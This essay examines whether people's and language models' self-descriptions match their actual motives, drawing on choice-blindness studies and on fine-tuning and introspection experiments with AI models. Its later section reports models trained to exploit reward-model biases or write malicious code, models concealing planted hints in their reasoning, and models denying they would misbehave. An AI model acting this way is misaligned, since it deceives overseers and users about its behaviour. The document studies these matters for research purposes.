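The most direct way to test whether a restrained motive remains is to remove the restraint and see whether the person acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to yell at a drunk outside his window but keeps quiet because he doesn't want rocks thrown at it. If he would yell as soon as the drunk was too far away to throw anything, fear was blocking the desire. When self-control is automatic, researchers could tire people or give them a distracting task, which would leave them less able to restrain themselves. Alcohol would be a worse choice, because it can change what people want as well as how well they hold back.

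Stress is a natural version of this test. Of the 17 people Martin came across who had lost PNSE, nine lost it during a very stressful period. If an old resentment came back within hours, towards the same person and over the same grievance, it had probably been there all along. General irritability would be weaker evidence, since severe stress can make anyone irritable. Martin did not interview these people fully, so their accounts don't show which kind of change occurred.

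Changing the circumstances can also reveal a motive that seems to have disappeared. Psychologists train a rat to fear a tone by following it with a shock, then play the tone repeatedly without the shock until the rat stops freezing. Mark Bouton and other researchers have found that the fear often returns if they move the rat to a different cage or wait. The rat had kept its fear while learning that the tone was safe in that cage. A participant who says that a family quarrel stopped upsetting him after seven years may likewise have learned to be calm only in certain settings. He could find out more by meeting his brother at their parents' old house than by sitting calmly with him in their usual café.

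A weak motive may have nothing restraining it, and may affect behaviour only when acting on it takes almost no effort. In a 2001 study by Itzhak Aharon and colleagues, heterosexual men pressed keys to keep photographs on a screen for longer or make them disappear sooner. They worked to keep looking at beautiful women but not at beautiful men, although they rated both as attractive. The man on campus could take the same test. If he pressed the keys to keep the women's photographs on the screen but still reported that nothing arose, he would have a motive that his self-model left out. If he treated them like photographs of furniture, probably only the turning of his eyes remained.

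Researchers would also have to rule out habits like Pilindavaccha's. A person with a motive wants an outcome, so they tend to find another way to get it when someone blocks the usual one. If the monks had persuaded Pilindavaccha to drop the insulting word and he had started snubbing them instead, they would have had reason to suspect contempt. If he had simply become more polite, the word would probably have been a habit.

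A single calm response is only weak evidence that a motive is absent rather than blocked. Suppose that a blocked motive would show itself in 60% of challenges, and that people without the motive would seem to show it in 5% by accident. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, one clear reaction makes a blocked motive 12 times as likely as an absent one (0.60 ÷ 0.05). One calm response makes an absent motive only about 2.4 times as likely as a blocked one (0.95 ÷ 0.40), and it takes three in a row to raise this to about 13. The calculation assumes that each challenge has an independent chance of getting past the person's restraint. If his self-control is strong enough to withstand every challenge, a blocked motive will show itself no more often than an absent one, and even a hundred calm responses won't help distinguish the two.

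## How a self-model changes the motives it describes

A self-model is part of the person whose motives it represents, so it may change them. For example, a man might tell his brother that he no longer resents him. This may be false when he says it and true a year later, because after saying it he begins to treat his brother as someone without a grudge would. Some philosophers think that changing motives is much of what self-models do. Their views are relevant to premise 3 of the argument for divergence, which holds that motives can drive behaviour without passing through the self-model.

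### Acting so as to make sense

The philosopher J. David Velleman thinks that people have a standing desire to understand what they are doing. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) he imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there. The walker stops until he remembers. People usually avoid such moments by forming an idea of what they will do next and then doing it. If a thirsty woman thinks "I'm going to make some tea", going to the kitchen will make sense to her and wandering into the garden won't. Her desire to understand herself therefore gives her a motive to make the tea, in addition to her thirst.

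In *The Self as Narrator*, Velleman (2006) extends the idea to the stories people tell about their lives. Daniel Dennett had compared the self to a fictional character whom the brain invents. Velleman agrees that people partly invent themselves, but he thinks the story can still be true because the person who tells it also acts it out. A man who thinks of himself as patient may let a queue-jumper go, partly because losing his temper would leave him puzzled about himself. If he does this often enough, he becomes patient. He could also revise his story to fit his behaviour, deciding after an outburst that he is less patient than he thought.

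In a 1980 experiment, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. Almost half predicted that they would. When they were later asked to do it, about 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Making a prediction therefore closed more than half of the gap between what people predicted and what they would otherwise have done. But they may have agreed because refusing would have embarrassed them, not because it would have puzzled them. The effect is also unreliable. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that students who predicted whether they would vote were more likely to do so, but a larger study in 2003 found no clear effect.

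"Making sense" is also ambiguous. An action can make sense because it fits what a person knows about his psychology, or because it fits the story he tells about his life. A shy man who speaks up at a meeting acts out of character, but if he thinks of this as the year he learned to speak up, his action fits that story. We can't use Velleman's theory to predict whether he will speak unless we know which kind of sense he wants his actions to make. People can also act out of character deliberately. Velleman can reply that the desire to make sense is one motive among several and is sometimes outweighed, but then people only tend to act as their self-narratives describe.

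Velleman accepts premise 3, with a qualification. In a 1992 paper he describes meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. They end up shouting at each other, and the friendship ends. He realises only afterwards that old grievances had led him to provoke the quarrel. Velleman would attribute what he said to his resentment rather than to himself. On this view motives can bypass the self-model, but the resulting behaviour isn't fully the person's own action. An explanation of why the friendship ended still has to include the grievances.

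### Living up to an avowal

Victoria McGeer puts more weight on other people. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, she discusses Richard Moran's thought experiment about a woman who knows everything about her own mind but has no power to affect it. The woman knows her thoughts as a telepath would know a stranger's, and something is badly wrong with her as an agent even though her self-knowledge is perfect. McGeer concludes that people's authority about themselves doesn't come from accuracy. On McGeer's account, when someone says what she wants, she considers which attitude would be appropriate and commits herself to acting accordingly. McGeer calls the result "maker's knowledge".

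McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares this with chess. When an opponent makes a nonsensical move, a player assumes that one of them has made a mistake and needs correcting, rather than trying to work out what other rules he might be following. McGeer thinks people treat each other's statements about themselves in much the same way. The woman who has owned an Italian textbook for six years believes that she wants to learn Italian, and a friend may ask why she never opens it. If she starts studying and gets interested, she acquires the motive that she had only claimed to have. If she admits that she doesn't want to learn, she corrects her self-model. She can also say that she has been busy, in which case the mismatch remains.

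McGeer's account depends on premise 3, because if people's motives could move them only as they described, nobody would ever need correcting. Her account casts more doubt on premise 2, which says that distinct states can vary independently. When people hold each other to their word, a person's motive and their description of it may not differ for long.

But this kind of correction works only when the mistake shows in behaviour. The man who phoned his mother every Sunday said he did it because she was lonely. Someone who really had that motive would have phoned just as often, so nobody had grounds to challenge him until her reproaches stopped. A person can also act in line with a desire they claim to have without coming to have it. Someone who says she loves hosting Christmas may do it well every year while wishing she were somewhere else.

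### Which thoughts come to mind

Byrnes proposes a narrower mechanism. In his theory, the concepts in the self-model call up other thoughts, so the self-model helps determine what comes to mind. This matters because a motive can't affect a decision if the relevant thought never arises. The self-model has no special power in his theory to control decisions directly.

One of his examples is losing track of time in absorbed work. Suppose a programmer has promised to be home by six. While she is absorbed in fixing a bug, she doesn't have the thoughts about how her evening is going that usually make her look at the clock. At half past seven she wants to be home for dinner as much as ever, but she has had no occasion to weigh that desire against fixing the bug.

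His other example concerns dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to alternate between identities. If she makes a promise as one identity, the promise may not come to mind when another takes over. If it does, it may seem like somebody else's promise, and so not motivate her as her own promises do. The memory itself probably survives, because in 2003 Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues found that patients who reported this kind of amnesia showed memory for material they had learned as another identity. This fits Byrnes's account, but it also suggests that patients' self-models can be wrong about what they have forgotten.

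This account does not undermine Premise 3, since many attractive thoughts are not about the self. It also suggests a way to tell a motive that lacked a cue from one that has changed. If the programmer's phone buzzes at a quarter to six and she packs up at once, her motive was intact and needed only a reminder. If describing herself as devoted to her work had weakened her wish to be home, the buzz would have made less difference.

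### Preferences after a false choice

Since the 1950s psychologists have claimed that people come to like what they choose. In the usual experiment, people rate some pictures, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen picture's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this pattern can appear even when the choice doesn't change what people like. They found it when they collected both sets of ratings before the choice. Any single rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes a picture. The choice gives more information about a preference the person already had, so the second rating tends to agree with the choice.

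Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides at random which picture people think they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated their card trick with 40 people, who each received the wrong face three times. After explaining a choice, participants rated both faces in the pair. They then chose from each pair again, with no swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

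When participants received the face they had chosen, they chose it again 93% of the time. After a swap, they chose their original face again 57% of the time. This fell to 44% when they hadn't noticed the swap, so they then chose the face they had first rejected slightly more often. In the final ratings, the originally chosen face was ahead by 1.2 points out of 10 without a swap and by only 0.2 with one, mostly because participants rated the rejected face higher after a swap.

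A swap also gives people longer to look at the rejected face, and people often come to like what they have seen more of. To test this explanation, the researchers openly gave 20 other people either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, and let them look at it for ten seconds. These people later repeated their first choice 88% of the time after holding the chosen face and 78% after holding the rejected one, a difference that could be due to chance. For another 20 people, who went through the usual deception, the figures were 83% and 62%. Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure is not the mechanism. Exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the drop without deception was nearly half as large as the drop with it, and groups of 20 are too small to show that exposure contributes nothing.

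Johansson and colleagues suggest that participants infer what they like from what they believe they did, as an observer would. This idea is called self-perception theory. Its main rival, cognitive dissonance theory, holds that people change an attitude to relieve the discomfort of having acted against it. Sleegers et al. (2024) failed to replicate one of dissonance theory's major experimental designs, as they discuss in *When replication fails*, but they don't claim to have disproved the theory.

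### Political attitudes a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports similar experiments on political opinions, which people tend to care about more than which of two strangers is prettier. In the first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as that the state should take over schools from local councils. They then went through four of their answers with an experimenter, after the tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale.

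Half the participants only had to say what position each mark showed, and the other half also had to explain why they held it. Both groups could correct answers, and they corrected 48% of the false ones. They rated the same issues again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. In a second experiment with the same procedure, 232 people corrected 50% of the false answers. The table gives the share of later answers that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

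| | Accepted the false answer | Corrected the false answer | Saw their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, same session | 73% | 10% | 11% |
| First experiment, a week later | 41% | 10% | 12% |
| Second experiment, same session | 67% | 6% | 13% |
| Second experiment, a week later | 47% | 8% | 17% |

The first column probably exaggerates the effect. People tended to accept false answers on issues where they had been less confident, and such opinions might have drifted anyway. Counting every false answer, corrected or not, is fairer because the tablet chose at random which answers to falsify. On a 100-point scale, false answers shifted attitudes by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. A week later the shifts were about 5 and 7 points. The average change is small, but people had corrected half of these false answers on the spot.

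The evidence that explaining a false answer strengthens its effect is mixed. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who had given reasons for it shifted about 10 points further than those who had only read out the position. But people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the false answers, so the ones they accepted may have concerned opinions they held more weakly. When Strandberg and colleagues included the corrected answers, giving reasons made no significant difference in either experiment. People who accepted a false answer and argued for it at length also didn't shift more than people who argued briefly.

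A view on who should run schools is also quite different from a motive, and the experiments didn't record whether anyone later signed a petition or voted differently. The study of faces is better evidence here because participants at least made new choices.

### Whether people notice the deception

Newer studies cast doubt on whether people miss the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments in which 64 people chose between photographs on a screen while a camera recorded their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them, and participants often did not report swaps they had noticed. Johansson and colleagues had argued that their own participants were unaware of the swaps, citing a study in which pupils did not widen after unreported swaps.

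If participants knew they were holding the wrong photograph, their beliefs about what they had chosen never changed and cannot explain any later change in preference. They may instead have talked themselves into liking a picture by praising it. But a pupil reaction doesn't prove that they knew, because a pupil can react to an unexpected image before the person has worked out what is odd about it. Participants in the 2025 study also had more chances to become suspicious, since each saw eight swaps, compared with three in the study of faces. Some comparisons rested on very few people. In the first experiment, only 11 had usable data for swaps they never reported.

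In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*). These participants may have noticed errors more quickly or been more willing to mention them. Politeness alone doesn't easily explain the political results, since many people gave the reversed opinion on a paper form a week later. But they might have remembered what they had told the experimenter and wanted to look consistent.

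How long the effect lasts is also uncertain. Taya and colleagues found in 2014 that swapped faces changed people's preferences at first but not a week later. *Does choice change preferences*, a large online experiment with monetary lotteries, randomised people's first choices without deceiving them and found no sign that choosing something makes people prefer it. Lotteries have stated odds and prizes, so they leave less room for inventing reasons than faces or school policies do. Strandberg's second experiment replicated the first, but in the same laboratory, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

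### Closing the gap from either side

If self-models can change motives, a divergence can end either because the person corrects the self-model or because the motive changes to fit it. In the earlier example, the woman looking for a flat gave rent a weight of 0.6 and light a weight of 0.1 when she chose, but believed the weights were 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose that each month her beliefs move a tenth of the way towards her actual weights, because she notices what she chooses, and her actual weights move three tenths of the way towards her beliefs, because she keeps telling people how much she loves light. The gap then shrinks by 40% a month, and three quarters of that reduction comes from changes in her motives. Both sets of weights end up near 0.3 for rent and 0.4 for light.

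If the two speeds were reversed, both sets would end up near 0.5 for rent and 0.2 for light. Her self-model ends up accurate in either case, but in the first she would now choose flat B, by 6.3 points to 5.4, and in the second she would still choose flat A, by 6.6 to 5.3. Someone who met her only at the end couldn't tell from her self-model's accuracy which had happened.

So a later match between her description and her motives doesn't show that the description was true when she gave it. If she says in January that she cares most about light, but this only becomes true by December, she was wrong in January, though her friends may remember her as having always known what she wanted. To find out whether she was right in January, someone would have needed to record her choices then, before she had talked about them much.

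This also complicates the studies that compare reported weights with choices. Morris and colleagues told participants from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Some may have settled early on a description such as "I go by size" and then followed it for the rest of the 100 trials. Their reports would then be accurate partly because the description had shaped their choices. Comparing each person's first 20 choices with the last 20 would give some idea of how often this happens.

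### Hunger, addiction and akrasia

Self-descriptions probably have the most influence on motives that little else sustains. In *Preference change through choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) call the choice of "cake or death", from an Eddie Izzard sketch, one of the last safe places for the theory that people have stable preferences. They also grant that a famished person will nearly always want food. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944 and 1945, 36 conscientious objectors volunteered to live on roughly half their usual food for six months. Although they had strong ideals about why they were there, many became obsessed with food and a few broke the diet.

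Beliefs about oneself have some influence on eating. In 1998 Paul Rozin and colleagues offered two people with severe amnesia a second lunch shortly after their first, and then a third. They had forgotten the earlier meals, and usually ate the second lunch and started on the third. But they lacked a belief about what they had eaten, not about what they wanted, and nothing suggests that a hungry person can lose her appetite by describing herself as uninterested in food.

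Addiction is similar. A smoker who announces that she has quit is describing herself and making a public commitment, and she usually means it. Yet reviews of unaided attempts to quit find that only about 3% to 5% of people are still not smoking six to twelve months later. Her announcement may help most when it leads her to change her surroundings, by throwing out her ashtrays or avoiding a friend who smokes. She then encounters fewer triggers, though her craving may be as strong as before when she does encounter one.

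Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia. A man lying in bed while his train gets closer may accurately report that he thinks he should get up and that he expects to stay there until the last minute. His self-model matches his motives, but he stays in bed anyway. If Velleman is right, the description may even make things worse, because staying in bed fits his view of himself as hopeless in the mornings. Promising a neighbour a lift to the station might do more to get him up.

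## Language models' self-descriptions tested against trained-in drives

Researchers can fine-tune a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to have a preference and then ask the model about it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples so that it produces similar outputs. This way, researchers don't have to wait for chance to reveal a motive, as happened with the man whose reason for phoning his mother every Sunday was unclear until she stopped reproaching him.

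Researchers choose the preference they train into a model, so they know a cause of its choices without relying on its self-description. They can make the preference arbitrary, so that the model can't guess it from general knowledge, and ask about it in a new conversation that contains none of the model's earlier choices. They can also alter the model's internal activity and see what changes. A trained preference counts as a motive because it disposes the model towards some outcomes.

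### Accurate choices before accurate reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines that differ in five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, worked out which machine Samsa would prefer, and trained the model on many such choices without including the weights in the training examples.

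The researchers then estimated the model's weights from its new choices, as an observer could do for the woman looking for a flat. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state its weights as numbers. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this design with two OpenAI models. The table gives correlations from both studies.

| | Trained weights and weights estimated from choices | Estimated weights and reported weights |
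|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, earlier in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the researchers deliberately produced a model that had largely learned the preferences but couldn't report them accurately. More training on choices alone closed most of that gap, although they had never trained the model to report anything.

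Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the 32B model but never became good at reporting. Two of them ended up with reports that tended to run opposite to their choices, and the researchers can't explain why. The researchers picked the 32B model's training settings from 15 random combinations, partly because those settings produced accurate reports. The result therefore shows that accurate reports can emerge, but not how often they do.

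Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between models with accurate and inaccurate self-reports. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the trained preferences seemed to move to earlier layers as the reports improved. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, its reports became markedly more accurate. They suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough.

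The researchers then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same new character, but one reported accurately and the other inaccurately. For each model, they measured which parts of the newly trained material contributed to its choices and which to its reports. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the accurate models, the same stored information apparently helped produce both the choice and the report.

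Scores overlapped between the groups, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are wrong. An accurate model with a low score might be confabulating, reaching the right answer through a process unconnected to its choices. All 32 accurate models were built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and the others on the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions might explain part of the result.

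### Training models to report

Plunkett and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could have guessed their preference weights. The original models, which had not been trained on the new preferences, gave weights that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with those the trained models used. Guessing therefore explains little of the accuracy in the table.

They then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. When the models chose for new characters, relying on preferences that nobody had deliberately instilled, the training also raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

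Plunkett and colleagues compare this accuracy with the average of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose because the human figure is an average of correlations calculated for each person, while the models' figures are calculated from hundreds of weights pooled across characters.

The experiment also doesn't establish that the models were describing themselves. They were choosing as Macbeth or Gregor Samsa, so they may have learned about a character instead, just as a novelist can state a character's tastes accurately without introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to use certain weights may also have made it disposed to report them without introspection.

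### Behaviours that nobody described to the model

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues avoided the problem of characters by training general tendencies into models. Some models learned from examples to take risky options and others to take safe ones. Plunkett and colleagues report that the models could then describe these tendencies with significant accuracy, though nothing in the conversation revealed them. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write code with security flaws, and it described its code as insecure.

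The training examples showed the behaviour without labelling it, so the models weren't repeating a description they had read there. But training that makes a model more likely to choose risky options could also make it more likely to use words such as "bold", including when it describes itself. The description would then be accurate because it shares a cause with the behaviour, even though the model had never examined its behaviour.

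Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, got models to describe their own trained-in behaviour by making a very small addition to each model. A single direction in a model's internal activity captured most of the effect, but the direction differed between tasks. This is some evidence that the models have several separate links between a behaviour and its description, rather than a general ability to examine themselves.

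### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Models do much worse when asked about tendencies that nobody has just trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour in 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The nine sets of tests covered tendencies such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules. In one, a user disputes a correct answer, and the researchers count how often the model gives in on each subject.

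Each model predicted its own behaviour, then answered the same question about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves were also tested as predictors of the first model's behaviour. The table gives the average correlations between predicted and actual behaviour.

| Information supplied | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
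|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Showing a model the test questions improved its predictions, but asking it about itself did not. Its answers fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). When Blandfort and Pawar supplied records of a model's past behaviour, a different model made better predictions from them than the model itself did. The largest models were no better at direct self-prediction, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

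On some tests, models differed little from one another. They mostly find the same academic subjects difficult, for instance, so knowledge of AI in general is enough to predict where they will fail. But models also predicted their own behaviour poorly on tests where they differed a great deal. When they saw the exact questions, their predictions added a little to what the average behaviour of other models already predicted, so those predictions may contain some information specific to each model.

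These results are consistent with the studies of trained weights. When a model chooses a washing machine, it can use the same information to make the choice and to report what mattered. How often it gives in to users is a pattern across many conversations on dozens of subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single step of its processing represents that pattern. Similarly, a person may know why she chose today's lunch but misjudge how often she gives in to her sister.

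Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict it in some narrow cases, but the gains didn't extend broadly to other behaviours or kinds of question. The fine-tuning also changed the behaviour, so a model could learn to describe accurately how it behaved before the training.

### Personality questionnaires

In an earlier study, *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap using human personality tests. They gave 12 models questionnaires on traits such as agreeableness and self-control, followed by behavioural tasks. One task used a card game to measure risk-taking. Another measured whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

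Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

This is weaker evidence of false self-description than it may seem, because the researchers judged the models by how traits and behaviour go together in people. If people who call themselves agreeable tend to conform, but a model that calls itself agreeable doesn't, the model may combine traits differently from people rather than describe itself falsely. The questionnaires would still be a poor guide to how it behaves.

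Another part of the study depends less on that comparison. When the researchers instructed models to adopt an agreeable personality, the models rated themselves much higher on agreeableness, but the instruction had only weak and inconsistent effects on whether they gave way to users. A model's self-description seems to be much easier to change than its behaviour.

### Explanations of a single answer

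Models can also be wrong about how they reached an answer they have just given. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the approximate size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

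The school method gives the right answer, and most people would describe the same method, so someone who can't see the model's internal activity would have no reason to doubt the explanation. Like the stocking shoppers' reasons, the explanation may come from general beliefs. But a method of addition isn't a motive, so the case shows only that a model can misdescribe its own processing.

A hint that influences a model's answer is closer to a motive. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models used hints researchers had planted in their prompts but acknowledged them in only a minority of the written reasoning.

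### Correct reports without privileged access

Even a correct self-report may come from information that anyone could use. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model that has just written a wild, disjointed sentence can infer from it that its temperature is high. This might count as introspection under the "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires only that a report depend in the right way on what is happening inside the model.

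Song and colleagues think this definition is too weak, because another model could read the same sentence and draw the same conclusion. In their experiments, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged other models' temperatures. They propose that a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

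Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that, after fine-tuning, models predicted their own responses to a prompt better than other models could. But as they acknowledge, a model might do this by silently working out its response and then reporting some feature of it. Similarly, you could predict which film you would choose by choosing one in your head, without learning why you chose it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection. A model's judgement that a film review is positive depends on its internal activity, as all its outputs do, but nobody calls that judgement introspection. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent something about its own states, for example that it guessed an answer. Philosophers who think, as Carruthers does, that people know themselves by interpretation could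 reject this requirement, and Singh and colleagues say their criticism doesn't concern that weaker notion of self-knowledge.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey tested for privileged access by changing a model's internal activity directly. In experiments he first published in 2025 and describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activity. On some trials he added the pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and on others he added nothing. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

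*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected about 20% of concept injections and rarely raised false alarms. Sometimes a model reported an injection before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have noticed the change by reading its own output. An outsider couldn't have detected the injection from the prompt either. The experiment therefore meets the requirement of privileged access better than the temperature test does.

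Lindsey cautions that a model may correctly identify an injected concept and still make up other details in its report. One model correctly reported that something had happened and named the concept. It also described the concept as overly intense and standing out unnaturally, but that description may have come from the wording of the prompt.

Models' apparent success at detecting injections might also come from a bias towards answering "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports Godet's finding that injections can push a model towards "yes" even on unrelated questions that it would normally answer with "no". But Godet also found that a model still beat chance on a version of the test that didn't involve answering yes or no.

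Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't alter its internal activity. Two open models that had passed a version of the original test often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when they offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. The Claude models that Lindsey had used might have done better, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test them.

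Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that a model can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept. A person might similarly notice that she is behaving oddly towards a colleague but give the wrong reason. An accurate account of one's motives requires both noticing that something is there and knowing what it is.

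### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which parts of a model's internal activity the model can report. They developed a method for finding patterns that make a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

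That result is unsurprising because the researchers selected these patterns for their effect on words. In a more informative test, they split the model's broader representation of each concept into the part made up of these patterns and the remainder, then swapped each part separately at equal strength. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Yet the first part accounted for only about 6% or 7% of the variation in the representation.

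A model can also use information that is not in this reportable form. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the pattern for "adjective" didn't appear among its leading reportable concepts. When the researchers asked which part of speech came next, the pattern appeared while the model was processing the same passage. Asking about information that already guides the output can apparently make that information reportable.

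The method also revealed traces of the bad behaviour that researchers had trained into two models. One had learned to exploit biases in the systems used to score its answers, and its patterns included "reward" and "bias". The other had learned to write malicious code, and its patterns included "secretly" and "trick". An outsider could therefore find signs of a trained drive without asking the model to describe itself. However, the method is approximate and mainly detects concepts that correspond to a single word or part of one, so a missing word doesn't show that a drive is absent.

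### Imitated and trained self-descriptions

Language models learn from human writing, in which many people explain what they want and why they acted. A model can therefore give a fluent account of its reasons without drawing on any information about itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds is an example, because textbooks describe carrying the 1, but few texts describe the two pathways the model used.

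Developers train models in how to answer users, including how to speak about themselves. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after this kind of training. Afterwards the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less from one attempt to the next. This consistency may show only that developers rewarded a consistent way of talking, whereas in a person consistency is often a reason to believe her account of her character.

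Blandfort and Pawar found that, on tests where a high score meant harmful behaviour, models predicted lower scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap averaged 15 percentage points when the models had only a description of the situation. On one test of dangerous tendencies, they almost always denied that they would misbehave, but gave more varied and informative answers about AI agents in general. Asking the models about themselves apparently suppressed information that they could otherwise use.

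A model might give such a denial because its training favoured modest, reassuring answers about itself, even if it has no self-model that contradicts the denial. In that case, the model isn't lying. Blandfort and Pawar say their tests can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

A trained self-description can also be true. Suppose a company trains a model to give cautious medical advice and to call itself cautious. The description matches the behaviour because the company chose both, and it might not change if the behaviour did. A hospital could test this by fine-tuning the model on examples of bold advice that contain no self-descriptions. If the model still called itself cautious, its self-description would not depend on the tendency it described. Betley and colleagues used this kind of design, and their models' self-descriptions changed with their behaviour.

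Training a model in what to say can also change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the related patterns from its internal activity. By contrast, the instruction to be agreeable changed little except the models' self-ratings.

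## How much a self-description shows

A self-description is good evidence only if the person would probably have said something else had it been false. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the room is 20 degrees, but nobody can learn the temperature from it.

In an invented example, 100 people in a group of 200 are stressed. When asked, 95 of the unstressed people and 30 of the stressed people say they have no stress. Someone who gives that answer has a 24% chance of being stressed (30 out of 125), down from 50% before answering. If 90 of the stressed people give that answer, the chance falls only to 49% (90 out of 185).

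Someone's admission that she is stressed can be good evidence even when her denial would be almost no evidence. In the first version, 70 stressed people and 5 unstressed people say that they are stressed, so an admission raises the chance that someone is stressed to 93%. In the second version, only 10 stressed people admit it, but an admission still raises the chance to 67%.

An extreme case is a language model trained to call itself cautious whatever it does. Its self-description is no evidence of caution.

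### The meditators who reported no stress

To apply this to the three participants who told Martin they were calm while others saw signs of strain, we would need to know what share of stressed people in PNSE say "no stress". Three out of three suggests that many do, but even a random sample of three would leave open anything from about 37% to 100%, because at 37% all three would still say it about one time in 20. If we keep the other invented figures, the chance of stress after a denial could be anywhere from 28% to 51%.

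The three were not a random sample either. Martin visited them because their circumstances seemed bad enough. He didn't question the partners of participants whose lives were going well, and some of those partners might also have mentioned poor sleep and tense muscles.

A starting figure of 50% is also too low for a man whose father and sister have died within a week. If 90% of people in his position are stressed, his denial lowers the chance that he is stressed to 74% in the first version of the example and leaves it at about 90% in the second.

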